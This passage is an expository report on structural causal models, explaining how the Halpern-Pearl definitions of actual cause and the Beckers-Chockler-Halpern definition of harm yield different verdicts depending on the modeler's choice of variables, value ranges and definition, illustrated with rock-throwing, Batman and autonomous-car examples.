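# How formal definitions of harm, intent and manipulation depend on the chosen causal model

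## Causal models and how a verdict is read from them

Computer scientists and philosophers have written formal definitions of harm, intent, deception and manipulation that are precise enough for a program or a court to apply to a particular action. These definitions rest on causal models, which list the relevant variables and give equations for how they affect one another. Two models of the same events can produce opposite verdicts. Suppose an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead, too close for the driver of the autonomous car to take over in time. It steers into the safety fence, injuring him. The driver and the manufacturer agree on what happened but disagree on whether the car harmed him.

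The case comes from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022). They argue that an autonomous system needs a formal definition of harm because it has no informal understanding of harm to guide it. They also claim that the two sides in the driver's dispute cannot debate it until each has made its causal assumptions explicit, though they do not expect a causal model to settle the dispute by itself.

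Harm is something that an action causes on a particular occasion. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, distinguishes general causal claims, such as "smoking causes lung cancer", from claims of actual causation, such as "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year". Actual causation, the kind that harm involves, has proved very hard to define.

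### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model describes a situation by variables and their values. The use of structural equations seems to go back to Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed the framework that most of this literature uses. In symbols, a model M is a pair (S, F). The first element, the signature S, has three components:

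- the exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model;
- the endogenous variables, whose values the model's equations determine;
- a range for every variable, which is the set of values it can take.

F supplies one structural equation for each endogenous variable, giving its value as a function of the other variables.

The usual illustration is a forest fire. An arsonist drops a lit match in a dry forest, lightning strikes a tree, and the forest burns down. Halpern uses three endogenous variables, each with the range {0, 1}: MD for the dropped match, L for the lightning and FF for the forest fire. One exogenous variable U has pairs (i, j) as its values, and the equations are:

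- MD = i
- L = j
- FF = max(L, MD)

Because the last equation takes the maximum, either event alone is enough for a fire. Halpern calls this the disjunctive scenario. In the conjunctive scenario, the forest burns only when both events occur, so the equation becomes FF = min(L, MD).

A context, written u, is one setting of the exogenous variables, and it fixes what actually happens in the model. In the context (1, 1), the arsonist drops the match and lightning strikes, so FF = 1 in both scenarios. This literature mostly uses acyclic models, in which the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. An acyclic model has exactly one solution in each context.

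An intervention sets a variable to a value by replacing its equation and leaving the others unchanged. To find out what would have happened without the lightning, one replaces L = j with L = 0 and solves the equations again. In the disjunctive scenario, the match still starts the fire. This result is written (M, u) ⊨ [L ← 0] (FF = 1), meaning that in model M and context u, if L were set to 0, FF would be 1. An intervention can change only the variable it sets and those downstream of it. *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) gives the example of a barometer: a fall in air pressure lowers the reading, but moving the needle up does not change the air pressure.

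The modeler has left oxygen and dry wood out of the endogenous variables and treated them as background conditions. Only endogenous variables can be causes or effects, so oxygen cannot be a cause of the fire in such a model, as Halpern and Pearl (2008) point out in *Causes and Explanations*, first published in 2005. Someone studying fires on Mount Everest would probably want to make oxygen endogenous.

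### The but-for test

Courts commonly ask whether an injury would have happened but for the defendant's act. In a causal model the question has an exact form. Let φ be the outcome, for example FF = 1. Then X = x is a but-for cause of φ in (M, u) if X = x and φ both hold there, and if X has some other value x′ such that

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ.

In words, the event and the outcome both occurred, and setting X to some other value would have prevented the outcome.

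The but-for test works in the conjunctive scenario. The fire needs both the lightning and the match, so each is a but-for cause. In the disjunctive scenario, neither is a but-for cause, because either one would have burned the forest without the other.

The but-for test also fails when a backup would have produced the same effect. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, describes two children, Suzy and Billy, who stand ready to throw stones at a window. Billy lets Suzy go first, and her stone breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy would have, and the window would have broken anyway. So Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause of the breakage, although we would naturally say that she broke the window. Legal scholars have known about this kind of failure since at least 1925.

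### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl proposed a definition that keeps the but-for idea and fixes these failures. In *Causality Without Causal Models*, Halpern and Pass (2025) list three versions of it: the original, the updated and the modified. They use the modified version, which Halpern introduced in 2015, because it is the simplest to state.

Let X stand for one endogenous variable or several together. Under the modified definition, X = x is an actual cause of φ in (M, u) if three conditions hold:

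- **AC1.** (M, u) ⊨ (X = x) and (M, u) ⊨ φ. Cause and effect both actually occurred.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of other endogenous variables, with actual values w in (M, u), and there are alternative values x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ. If one freezes the variables in W at the values they actually had, changing X removes the effect.
- **AC3.** X is minimal. No smaller part of X satisfies AC1 and AC2.

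AC3 prunes irrelevant detail. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would count as a cause of the fire whenever dropping the match did.

Halpern and Pass describe AC2, the main condition, as but-for causation conditional on something that is true in the actual situation. If W is empty, AC2 reduces to the but-for test. Suzy's throw shows why W is sometimes needed. Let ST = 1 if Suzy throws, BT = 1 if Billy throws and WB = 1 if the window breaks. The equations are BT = 1 − ST and WB = max(ST, BT), and in fact ST = 1, BT = 0 and WB = 1. Setting ST to 0 alone changes BT to 1, so the window still breaks. If BT is held at its actual value of 0, setting ST to 0 leaves the window whole. AC2 therefore holds with W = {BT}, and Suzy's throw is an actual cause.

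The same procedure gives a less familiar result for the disjunctive fire in the context (1, 1), where neither L = 1 nor MD = 1 is an actual cause. Setting L to 0 leaves FF = 1 because the match is still there. Freezing MD at its actual value of 1 also leaves FF = 1, since the match is enough for a fire, and freezing FF at its actual value of 1 rules out FF = 0. No choice of W therefore makes L = 1 an actual cause, and by symmetry the same holds for MD = 1.

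Setting both L and MD to 0 gives FF = 0, so the conjunction L = 1 ∧ MD = 1 satisfies AC2 with W empty. It also satisfies AC3, because neither event satisfies AC2 alone. The pair is therefore the actual cause of the fire, and Halpern calls each member "part of a cause".

### The 2005 version gives a different answer

The definition in Halpern and Pearl's 2005 article, which is the updated one, differs only in AC2. It allows W to take values that it did not actually have, and adds a second requirement to stop this freedom from making almost anything a cause. There must be values w′ for W such that:

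- the effect disappears when X = x′ and W = w′;
- the effect remains when X has its actual value x, even if any subset of W takes its values from w′ and any of the remaining variables are put back to their actual values.

To test whether the lightning is a cause, we take W = {MD} and set MD to 0, contrary to fact. There is then no fire if L = 0, but there is one if L = 1, whether MD stays at 0 or returns to its actual value of 1. Both requirements hold, so the lightning is a cause by itself, and so is the match. The 2005 article uses two arsonists instead of the match and the lightning, with the same result.

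Given the same model and context, the match is therefore a cause of the fire under the 2005 definition but only part of a cause under the modified one.

When two events each suffice for an outcome, the older answer is that each is a cause. Beckers (2026), in *Difference-Making without Making a Difference*, calls this the intuitive verdict, and Hitchcock reports that most people agree, though he allows that the two events may instead be parts of a joint cause. Halpern defends the modified definition because it distinguishes this disjunctive scenario from the conjunctive one, where each event is a cause in its own right. The 2005 definition gives the same list of causes in both.

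In the fire example, one can translate between the two vocabularies. Halpern proves that anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones, and that all three definitions accept every but-for cause. But a cause under an earlier definition need not be part of a cause under the modified one. For example, a lamp has three switches, each set to −1, 0 or 1, and lights if at least two of them match. Switch A is at 1 and switches B and C are at −1, so the lamp is on. A's setting matches neither of the others and seems to have had no influence. Yet the 2005 definition counts it as a cause, because if B were at 1, moving A from 1 to 0 would turn the lamp off. The modified definition does not allow this change to B, and under it A's setting is neither a cause nor part of one.

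The original 2001 definition differs again. Suppose A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C uses his own gun to shoot a prisoner dead. The original definition counts A's loading as a cause of the death, and Halpern and Pearl tightened AC2 in 2005 to deal with this example. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) restates a theorem that causes under the original definition are always single events, so a joint cause like the pair in the fire cannot arise.

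Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of actual cause is the right one. Others have kept proposing alternatives. Beckers counts seven from one pair of philosophers, Andreas and Günther, and proves that two are equivalent. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) notes that some authors have given up the search for a single definition and argue for pluralism. A statement that one event caused another in a model is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which definition it uses. This report uses the modified definition unless it says otherwise.

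### What the world settles and what the modeler chooses

Halpern and Hitchcock argue that it is not circular to define causation with a model that already contains causal information, because the equations do not specify what caused what. The equation FF = max(L, MD) covers every combination of lightning and match, but it does not by itself determine whether there was a fire. Actual causation also depends on what happened.

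Halpern and Hitchcock write that once the modeler has selected the variables, "the world determines which equations among those variables correctly represent the effects of interventions". For example, someone could in principle test whether the fire needs one ignition source or two by dropping a match in a similar forest on a day without lightning. But no experiment could establish that lightning, match and fire are the right things to model. Halpern and Hitchcock call that choice subjective, and they accept that judgments of actual causation are therefore partly subjective too.

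Their illustration is a serious traffic accident. A traffic engineer blames the road's design, an educator blames poor driver training, a sociologist blames the pub near the highway, and a psychologist blames the driver's recent breakup. All four answers are reasonable, and a suitable choice of variables can accommodate each. The experts could still agree about what would have happened under any particular intervention.

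This view conflicts with much of the philosophical literature, which treats causation as something objective for philosophers to analyse. Hitchcock's later position softens the conflict. He argues that the world has an objective causal structure and that actual causation is a specialised concept laid over it, possibly as many-sided and hard to define as justice. He also sets two basic conditions on any model, that it give the variables their actual values and that it entail only true counterfactuals. These conditions rule out many models but still allow more than one. A model of Suzy's throw can satisfy them whether it contains only the throw and the broken window or also includes the stone's flight and impact.

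### What the definitions need besides equations

Actual causation requires only a model, a context and a named definition. A verdict of harm, intent or manipulation needs more, and the modeler has to supply the extra inputs too. Depending on the concept and on the definition, they include:

- **A utility function.** Beckers and colleagues add an outcome variable to the model and give each of its values a utility between 0 and 1. Someone must also decide whose utility it is. If a parent refuses a child ice cream, they suggest, the parent's utility may be the one to use.
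- **A baseline.** The actual outcome has to be compared with something, either a default utility, as in Beckers and colleagues, or the result of a default action, as in the rival account by Richens, Beard and Thompson.
- **Causal paths.** Sometimes only part of an action's influence should count. In an example from Halpern and Pass, gender affects a loan decision through salary and also through how reliable the applicant seems. Someone who regards only the salary path as legitimate can isolate it by freezing perceived reliability at its actual value. Richens and colleagues use paths in their definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues object that free choice among paths lets the modeler tailor the result.
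- **A reference set or the agent's beliefs.** Definitions of intent compare the agent's choice with alternatives that it might have taken, and may evaluate them in the agent's own subjective model.

Some accounts of causation also rank situations by how normal they are. A person who leaves work at 5:30 as usual and gets home ten minutes late because of heavy traffic will blame the traffic, although leaving at 5:20 would also have avoided the delay. Halpern and Hitchcock favour such a ranking but concede that the modeler must then justify it too. "Normal" can refer to statistics, social convention or moral obligation, and these may conflict.

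### Three ways to disagree

Two people who reach opposite verdicts may disagree about the facts. Halpern and Hitchcock distinguish doubt about the context (did this patient smoke?) from doubt about the equations (does smoking cause cancer?). Assigning probabilities to both gives a probability that one event caused another. More evidence can in principle narrow such a disagreement, at least for equations that experiments can test.

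They may instead disagree about the definition. Two investigators can agree on every fact about the disjunctive fire and use the same three variables, yet differ on whether the lightning was a cause, because one follows the 2005 version of the definition and the other follows the modified version.

They may also disagree about which variables belong in the model, which values those variables can take, what the baseline is, or which untestable assumptions the equations should contain. The driver and the car maker disagree about the model in this way, since they work with different lists of actions open to the car. To study how far verdicts depend on the chosen causal model, one holds the facts and the definition fixed and changes only the model.

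## Leaving a variable out or putting one in

The most basic change to a model is to add or remove a variable. The standard example is a second story about Suzy and Billy, in which both throw rocks at a bottle instead of Billy holding back. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Both throws are perfectly accurate, so Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy's had not. People generally agree that Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter and that Billy's did not. A causal model gives that answer only if it includes variables for whose rock hit.

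### Two throws and a bottle

Halpern and Hitchcock begin with three endogenous variables, each with the range {0, 1}: ST for Suzy's throw, BT for Billy's throw and BS for the bottle shattering. The context sets ST and BT to 1, and the equation for the bottle is

BS = max(ST, BT).

This is the disjunctive forest fire with two throws in place of the lightning and the match, so each definition gives the same result as before. Under the modified definition, the two throws together are the actual cause and each throw is part of it, while under the 2005 definition each throw is a cause by itself.

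Neither definition singles out Suzy, and no definition could do so from this model alone. Swapping ST and BT leaves the model and the context unchanged, so anything true of Suzy's throw is also true of Billy's. The model fits equally well a story in which Billy's rock arrives first or one in which both rocks arrive together.

The larger model adds SH for "Suzy's rock hits the bottle" and BH for "Billy's rock hits the intact bottle". The equations become:

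- SH = ST
- BH = min(BT, 1 − SH)
- BS = max(SH, BH)

When both children throw, SH = 1, BH = 0 and BS = 1. To test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, we freeze BH at its actual value of 0 and set ST to 0. Then SH = 0 and BS = max(0, 0) = 0, so AC2 holds with W = {BH}. Suzy's throw is now an actual cause by itself.

To test Billy's throw, we set BT to 0. Whichever other variables we freeze, SH is still 1 and the bottle still shatters, so Billy's throw is not a cause. It is not part of a cause either. Any combination of changes that keeps the bottle intact must include a change to ST or SH, and changing either of those is enough without also changing BT, so AC3 removes his throw from the combination. The 2005 definition gives the same two results in the larger model.

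In the three-variable model, the bottle shatters whenever Billy throws. The two added variables let the model represent a case where Billy throws and his rock fails to hit, even though Suzy does nothing. The test of Suzy's throw relies on that combination (ST = 0, BT = 1, BH = 0), which the model's equations would never produce. In *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, Halpern (2016) accepts that adding a variable "commits us to be able to intervene on it".

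### Which variable is missing

Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that when one event preempts another, a model must contain a variable whose value differs between the two stories to show which event caused the outcome. In the rock-throwing example, that variable is BH, which is 0 if Suzy's rock gets there first and 1 if Billy's does. In court, a lawyer who wants to show that one gunman's shot killed the victim rather than another's might present evidence that the bullet entered from the left. The model should then include the side of entry. It could instead include the time of death, if the other shot would have killed a few seconds later.

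This is also why three variables were enough in the story where Billy held back. There, BT itself was 0 if Suzy broke the window and 1 if Billy did.

More than one choice of extra variable fits the story. Halpern notes that replacing SH and BH with a series of variables for whether the bottle has shattered at each moment would give the same verdicts on the two throws.

Adding a variable often doesn't change which events count as causes. In the forest fire example, a modeler could add a small brush fire between the lightning and the forest fire without changing whether the lightning is a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock's intuition is that added variables change the actual causes only if they change the layout of the causal paths, for example by creating a new one. The three-variable rock model has one path from each throw to the bottle. The five-variable model adds a third path, from ST through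 SH and BH to BS, by which Suzy's hit keeps Billy's rock from hitting an intact bottle.

That is a good rule of thumb, but it has exceptions. Suppose a virus arrives on a computer (V = 1), a scanner quarantines it (Q = 1) and the files survive (F = 1). Let Q = V, and let F = 0 only when V = 1 and Q = 0. The files would also have survived without the virus, whether or not we freeze Q, so its arrival is not a cause of their survival. Now we add a variable N for malicious code on the disk. Let N = V, and let F = 0 only when N = 1 and Q = 0. There are still two paths from V to F, one through N and one through Q. But if we freeze N at 1 and set V to 0, the scanner does nothing and the files are lost. The virus's arrival is now a cause of the files' survival under both the modified and the 2005 definitions.

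### Batman's heart attack

Verdicts of harm inherit this dependence on variables, because harm involves causation. Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues propose, an event harms someone if two conditions hold:

- **H1.** The outcome has a lower utility for that person than the default utility.
- **H2.** The event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

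"Caused" in H2 refers to the modified definition, stated so that it names the alternative event and the alternative outcome.

They apply it to a case from the philosopher Bradley. Batman drops dead of a heart attack. A millisecond later, a flaming cannonball hits his body, and it would have killed him if he had been alive. Intuitively, the heart attack harmed him, but an account of harm based on the but-for test has to deny this because he would have died anyway.

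The three obvious variables are H for the heart attack, C for the cannonball hitting Batman and D for his death. Beckers and colleagues apply only the but-for account to these variables, but their own definition does no better if we take the natural equation D = max(H, C). Suppose being alive has utility 1, being dead has utility 0 and the default is 1. H1 holds because Batman is dead. H2 fails for the heart attack because setting H to 0 leaves D = 1, whether or not we hold C at its actual value, so the heart attack by itself does not harm him.

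The heart attack and the cannonball together satisfy both conditions, since Batman lives if neither occurs. So in this model, the cannonball, which hit Batman after he had died, has the same share in the harm as the heart attack that killed him.

Beckers and colleagues then add S for "Batman died of a heart attack" and K for "Batman is killed by the cannonball", with these equations:

- S = H
- K = min(C, 1 − S)
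- D = max(S, K)

If we hold K at its actual value of 0 and set H to 0, Batman lives. The heart attack, rather than its absence, therefore caused death rather than survival, so H2 holds and the heart attack harmed him. Holding K fixed excludes the cannonball in the same way as Billy's throw. Both models have the same utilities, default, definition and events.

The same paper describes an armed drone that bombs a refugee camp by mistake just before a rebel group would have killed everyone in it. If the model includes only whether the drone bombs the camp, whether the rebels are ready to attack and whether the refugees die, the bombing by itself does not count as harming the refugees. It does count as harm if the model also includes a variable for who killed them. A party allowed to choose the variables could therefore avoid a finding of harm by leaving out that variable, and the other side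 would have to insist on including it.

### One coarse model, two finer ones

A coarse model can often be made more detailed in more than one way, so the more detailed model is not always the one to trust.

Halpern discusses an example from Wolfgang Spohn in which a switch S connects a bulb L to one of two batteries. If S = 0, the bulb lights when battery A is in place (A = 1). If S = 1, it lights when battery B is in place (B = 1). Both batteries are in place and S = 1, so the bulb is on. Battery A seems irrelevant because the switch has disconnected it. But in a model with only these four variables, the 2005 definition counts A = 1 as a cause of the light. The modified definition counts it as part of a cause, because setting both A and S to 0 turns the bulb off and setting only one of them to 0 does not.

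To fix this, Halpern adds one variable for current arriving from A and another for current arriving from B. The first variable is actually 0. If we hold it at 0, setting S to 0 is enough to turn off the bulb, so S = 1 is a cause by itself and A = 1 is no longer part of a cause.

He then tells a second story in which L has the same equation but B acts as the switch. When B = 1, the bulb lights if A = 1 or S = 1, and when B = 0, it lights if A = 1 and S = 0. If we instead add variables for these two ways of lighting the bulb, A = 1 stays a cause under the 2005 definition and part of a cause under the modified one. Halpern finds that reasonable for the second story.

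Two modelers could therefore agree about every experiment on A, B, S and L and still add variables that lead them to opposite verdicts on battery A. An experiment on the added variables might distinguish between their models, for instance by breaking the connection between battery A and the bulb. But Halpern also says that a physical circuit may contain nothing that corresponds to these variables. He calls them "structuring" variables, which help a modeler organise a causal story. In that case there is nothing further to test, and the choice between the models is a matter of interpretation.

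Voting rules raise the same difficulty. In a case from Clark Glymour and colleagues, five people on a ranch vote on whether to go on a round-up. If the first two agree, their choice wins. Otherwise, other rules apply. The first two vote to go and the other three vote to stay, so everyone goes. If the model has variables only for the votes and the result, the 2005 definition counts all five votes as causes of going, including the three against it. Halpern shows that those three no longer count as causes once the model has a variable for each rule, recording whether it applied and what result it gave. He also shows that they count as causes again under a different description of the same voting rule.

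A modeler can also remove something from the list of possible causes by making it exogenous. In Jonathan Livengood's example, Jack and Jill live in a heavily Republican district, where neither votes and the Republican wins easily. Jack would have voted Republican but thought his vote would make no difference. Jill would have voted Democrat but was disgusted with the process. If the model lets each of them vote either way, both abstentions are causes of the Republican victory under the 2005 definition, because a Democratic vote from Jack would have mattered as much as one from Jill if enough other voters had switched sides.

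Suppose instead that their preferences are exogenous and only the decision to vote is endogenous. Jill's abstention is then still a cause, but Jack's is not, because he could only have added to the Republican total. Halpern compares this to how political analysts explain a close vote in Congress by the swing voters and take loyal supporters for granted. But he calls the solution "somewhat draconian", because it is unclear how strong a preference must be before it should be treated as exogenous.

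### Adding variables without changing the old relations

If modelers could add variables without restriction, they could get whatever verdict they wanted. Suppose someone adds a variable to the five-variable model that equals 1 whenever Billy throws, and that value alone is enough to shatter the bottle. This gives Billy's throw a second route to the bottle and makes it a cause again under the 2005 definition. But the new model contradicts the old one, because when BT = 1 and SH and BH are both set to 0, the bottle shatters in the new model but stays whole in the old one.

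Halpern rules out such additions by requiring a conservative extension. A model M′ is a conservative extension of M if it has the same exogenous variables, keeps all the endogenous variables of M and preserves every relation among them. In symbols, take any context u, any endogenous variable X of M and any setting w of the other endogenous variables W of M. Then for every value x,

(M, u) ⊨ [W ← w] (X = x) if and only if (M′, u) ⊨ [W ← w] (X = x).

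The two models therefore agree on every causal formula that contains only the old variables. Halpern compares moving from M to M′ with looking at the same situation through a better magnifying glass. The five-variable rock model is a conservative extension of the three-variable one, and both detailed circuit models are conservative extensions of the same four-variable model.

Adding a variable can also have the same effect as changing the definition. The original 2001 definition counted A's loading of the unfired gun as a cause of the prisoner's death, but it no longer does so if the model has a variable for "A loads the gun and B shoots it". Halpern proves that whenever the original definition accepts a single event as a cause and the 2005 definition rejects it, some conservative extension of the model makes the original definition reject it too. Part of the dispute about definitions can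 therefore be restated as a dispute about variables. Halpern adds that the variable his proof constructs can be unnatural, and that modelers are not always free to add one. For example, when engineers use causal models to trace software errors, the program's specification determines the variables.

### A verdict that never settles

Adding the variables SH and BH changed Billy's throw from a cause to a non-cause under the 2005 definition. Halpern and Hitchcock had asked whether adding more variables could keep reversing such a verdict. If it could, a lawyer would have good grounds to object to a case that rested on any one model in the series. If the verdict stopped changing at some model, that would be a strong reason to accept that model.

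Halpern later proved that the verdict on causation can alternate forever, even when every model is a conservative extension of the one before. His series of models starts with M₀, which has two endogenous variables, A and B, and one exogenous variable that sets both. In the actual context, A = B = 1. Neither variable depends on the other, so A = 1 is not a cause of B = 1.

**M₁ adds X₁.** The exogenous variable sets X₁ to 1 in the actual context. In M₁, B is still 1 unless A and X₁ are both 0. Without an intervention on X₁, changing A has no effect on B, as in M₀. But the 2005 definition lets us set X₁ to 0, contrary to fact, and B then equals A. When A = 1, B stays 1 if X₁ is returned to its actual value, so the definition's second requirement also holds. A = 1 is now a cause of B = 1.

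M₂ adds a variable Y₁, with Y₁ = X₁. B is now 0 in two cases: when A = 0 and X₁ = Y₁ = 0, and when A = 1 and X₁ differs from Y₁. M₂ behaves like M₁ unless someone intervenes on Y₁. But A = 1 is no longer a cause, because the second requirement of the 2005 definition now fails. With A = 1 and X₁ set to 0, restoring Y₁ to its actual value of 1 makes B = 0.

Adding another variable, X₂, makes A = 1 a cause again, adding Y₂ makes it no longer a cause, and this can continue indefinitely. The construction can start from any model in which A = 1 and B = 1 both hold and A and B are independent.

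The proof depends on setting X₁ to 0 when it is actually 1, which the modified definition does not allow. In M₁ we can therefore hold X₁ only at 1. B is then 1 whatever the value of A, so A = 1 is not a cause by itself.

In the actual context, the equation for B in M₁ is B = max(A, X₁), as in the disjunctive fire example. Setting both A and X₁ to 0 gives B = 0, but setting only one of them to 0 does not, so A is still part of a cause.

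In M₂, A = 1 is no longer even part of a cause. If we freeze Y₁ at 1 and set X₁ to 0, B becomes 0 while A is still 1. So X₁ = 1 is a cause by itself, and the pair containing A = 1 and X₁ = 1 fails AC3. The same reasoning applies to every later pair of steps.

| Model | Variable added | A = 1 under the 2005 definition | A = 1 under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| M₀ | none | not a cause | not part of a cause |
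| M₁ | X₁ | cause | part of a cause |
| M₂ | Y₁ | not a cause | not part of a cause |
| M₃ | X₂ | cause | part of a cause |
| M₄ | Y₂ | not a cause | not part of a cause |

The modified definition weakens the alternation but does not end it. If a court held people liable only for acts that are causes by themselves, the verdict on A would never change in this series, but if it held them liable for any part of a cause, the verdict would alternate just as it does under the 2005 definition.

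### What normality can stabilise

Halpern calls his result "somewhat disconcerting" but does not think it causes trouble in practice. For example, a child may first believe that throwing a rock is enough to shatter a bottle, and later learn that the rock has to hit it. After that, few discoveries should matter except in very abnormal circumstances.

To make this precise, he adds a normality ordering on worlds, where a world is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables. AC2 may use only worlds that are at least as normal as the actual one. A conservative extension must now also preserve how the old alternatives compare with the actual world. The ordering respects the equations for a variable if no world in which that variable departs from its equation is at least as normal as the actual world. In M₁, showing that A = 1 is a cause requires a world with X₁ = 0. The equation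 for X₁ gives 1 in this context, so an ordering that respects the equations for X₁ excludes that world, and A = 1 is still not a cause.

Halpern proves three results for the 2005 definition, all on the assumption that the ordering respects the equations for every added variable:

- If X = x is not a cause in M, it is not a cause in a conservative extension of M either, unless some smaller part of X = x was already a cause in M (Theorem 6.3).
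- A single variable has no smaller part, so a single-variable non-cause always stays a non-cause (Corollary 6.4).
- A cause cannot become a non-cause and then a cause again, whether it involves one variable or several (Corollary 6.5).

The exception for combinations is needed, as an example with two optical scanners that record the same vote shows. At first, one scanner's reading is a cause of the candidate's win, so the two readings together are not minimal and do not count as a cause. Adding a variable stops the single reading from being a cause, and the pair becomes one. Adding another variable then stops the pair from being a cause.

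Halpern concedes that the assumption behind all three results is "clearly quite a strong one". The ordering ranks worlds without regard to the context. In the three-variable rock model, the 2005 test of Suzy's throw uses a world in which neither child throws. That world departs from what the context dictates, but there is nothing abnormal about two children not throwing rocks. Requiring the ordering to respect the equations for a variable amounts to treating what actually happened with that variable as normal. Halpern thinks this is often reasonable for added variables, because people tend not to mention a variable when it has its expected value.

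The assumption has a bigger drawback under the modified definition. The result for single variables still carries over if we add the same normality condition to AC2. When every added variable obeys its equation, freezing it changes nothing, so any test that succeeds in the larger model would already have succeeded in the smaller one. But the assumption also rules out a verdict that the larger rock model was meant to give. Suzy's throw was only part of a cause in the three-variable model and is a cause by itself in the five-variable model, but only because of the world in which Billy throws, Suzy does not, and Billy's rock fails to hit. BH violates its equation in that world, so an ordering that respects the equation excludes it. The cause is then again the two throws together, provided that a world without any throws counts as normal enough.

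In the virus example, the same restriction helps, because it excludes the world in which malicious code is on the disk although no virus arrived. The virus is then no longer a cause of the files' survival. A modeler who uses the modified definition therefore has to argue for each added variable whether a departure from its equation is abnormal, rather than adopt the assumption for all of them. In the Batman example, the departure is a world where the cannonball hits him while he is alive and does not kill him. If that world is too abnormal to consider, the heart attack by itself no longer harms him, even in the five-variable model.

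## How finely actions and outcomes are divided

Two modelers who use the same variables can reach opposite verdicts if they give one of those variables a different range of values. Halpern and Hitchcock take an example from Schaffer in which a sergeant and a major both order some soldiers to march, and the soldiers march. The soldiers always obey orders, and if two orders conflict, they obey the higher-ranking officer.

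Let S stand for the sergeant's order, M for the major's order and A for what the soldiers do. Suppose each variable can be 0 or 1, where S = 0 and M = 0 mean that the officer gives no order. The natural equation is A = max(S, M), as in the disjunctive forest fire, so the two orders together are the cause and each is part of it. But this model has no values for conflicting orders, so it cannot represent the major's higher rank.

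Halpern and Hitchcock therefore add the value 2, for some other order. The soldiers now do what the major orders, and follow the sergeant only if the major is silent. Setting M to 2 stops the march, so the major's order is a cause by itself. Changing S alone never stops it, so the sergeant's order is no longer even part of a cause. (It is still a cause under the 2005 definition, which lets us set M to 0.)

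A modeler can also split an existing value of a variable. Halpern and Hitchcock call X′ a refinement of X if each value of X corresponds to a set of values of X′. Suppose a homeowner's front door is stuck and opens only if he gives it a solid push. A variable with the values "solid push" and "no solid push" is enough to model whether the door opens. But suppose he also forgot to turn off the alarm, and any push will trip it. "No solid push" covers both a gentle push, which trips the alarm, and no push, which doesn't, so the modeler has to split that value.

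### Harm and strict harm

Ranges matter even more for harm, because its definition compares what an agent did with the other values in the range. Let X = x be the action, O = o the actual outcome and d the default utility, and write util(o) for the utility of o. For a single variable X, the two conditions for harm that Beckers and colleagues apply to Batman's heart attack are, in symbols:

- **H1.** util(o) < d.
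- **H2.** For some alternative x′ in the range of X and some outcome o′ with util(o′) > util(o), setting X to x′ gives O = o′, possibly with other variables frozen at their actual values.

The action strictly harms the person if, for the same x′, a further condition holds:

- **H3.** util(o) ≤ util(o″), where o″ is the outcome of setting X to x′ with nothing frozen.

H3 excludes cases in which the alternative would have left the person worse off. The outcome o′ may occur only when some variables are held fixed, whereas o″ is what would actually have happened under the alternative. For a given alternative, H2 can hold while H3 fails only if util(o″) < util(o) < util(o′), which requires O to have at least three values. Beckers and colleagues think such cases are rare, and *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) drops H3 to simplify the exposition.

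Because H2 requires only one suitable alternative, adding a value to the range of X can create harm or make it strict but can never remove it, provided the rest of the model and the default stay the same. Someone who claims to have been harmed therefore has a reason to ask for a longer list of alternatives than the accused would want.

### The autonomous car

In the dispute over the autonomous car, the driver, Bob, is in a car that will hit the stationary car within 8 seconds, and the manufacturer assumes as standard that a driver needs 10 seconds to react. Suppose the manufacturer therefore gave the car only two options in such cases: do nothing (F = 0) or steer into the safety fence (F = 1).

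C = 1 means that there is a stationary car ahead, FH = 1 that Bob's car hits the fence, and CH = 1 that it hits the stationary car. The value of O is also Bob's utility: 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 for the injury from the fence, and 0 for the more severe injury from hitting the stationary car. The default utility is 1. The equations are:

- F = C
- FH = F
- CH = min(C, 1 − FH)
- O = 0.5 if FH = 1; O = 0 if FH = 0 and CH = 1; O = 1 if both are 0

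In the actual context, C = 1, so F = 1, FH = 1, CH = 0 and O = 0.5. H1 holds because 0.5 is below the default. For H2, we freeze CH at its actual value of 0 and set F to 0. The car then hits nothing and O = 1. Steering into the fence rather than doing nothing therefore caused a mild injury rather than none, so the car harmed Bob.

To test H3, we set F to 0 and hold no other variables fixed. This gives CH = 1 and O = 0, which is worse than what happened, so H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can argue that the car was justified in harming Bob, since doing nothing would have strictly harmed him.

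Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could then have swerved around the stationary car using the oncoming lane. In his model, F has a third value, 2, for alerting him. Setting F to 2 gives O = 1, so all three conditions hold with x′ = 2 and the car strictly harmed him.

Besides adding a value to the range of F, Bob has to change the equation CH = min(C, 1 − FH), under which the car hits the stationary car whenever it misses the fence, even if it has alerted him. He needs CH = 0 when F = 2, which is a claim about his driving. If he would have reacted too slowly, as the manufacturer's standard implies, an alert would have led to the same collision as doing nothing, and the harm is still not strict. The two sides therefore disagree about the equation as well as the range, and tests of drivers' reactions could help settle the disagreement about the equation.

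The range of the outcome matters too. Suppose O has only the values "injured" and "unhurt". H2 still holds, because Bob is unhurt if we set F to 0 and freeze CH at 0. If we freeze nothing, setting F to 0 leaves him injured, which now counts as the same outcome as the actual one. H3 then holds as well, so the car strictly harmed Bob even though it had only two options. Dividing the actions more finely or the outcomes more coarsely can therefore favor Bob over the manufacturer.

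If the modeler leaves out FH and CH and computes O directly from F and C, the harm disappears. As long as C = 1, setting F to 0 then always gives O = 0, so no better outcome is available for H2.

| Car's options | Values of O | FH and CH in the model | Harm | Strict harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| do nothing, fence | 0, 0.5, 1 | yes | yes | no |
| do nothing, fence, alert (Bob reacts in time) | 0, 0.5, 1 | yes | yes | yes |
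| do nothing, fence, alert (Bob reacts too late) | 0, 0.5, 1 | yes | yes | no |
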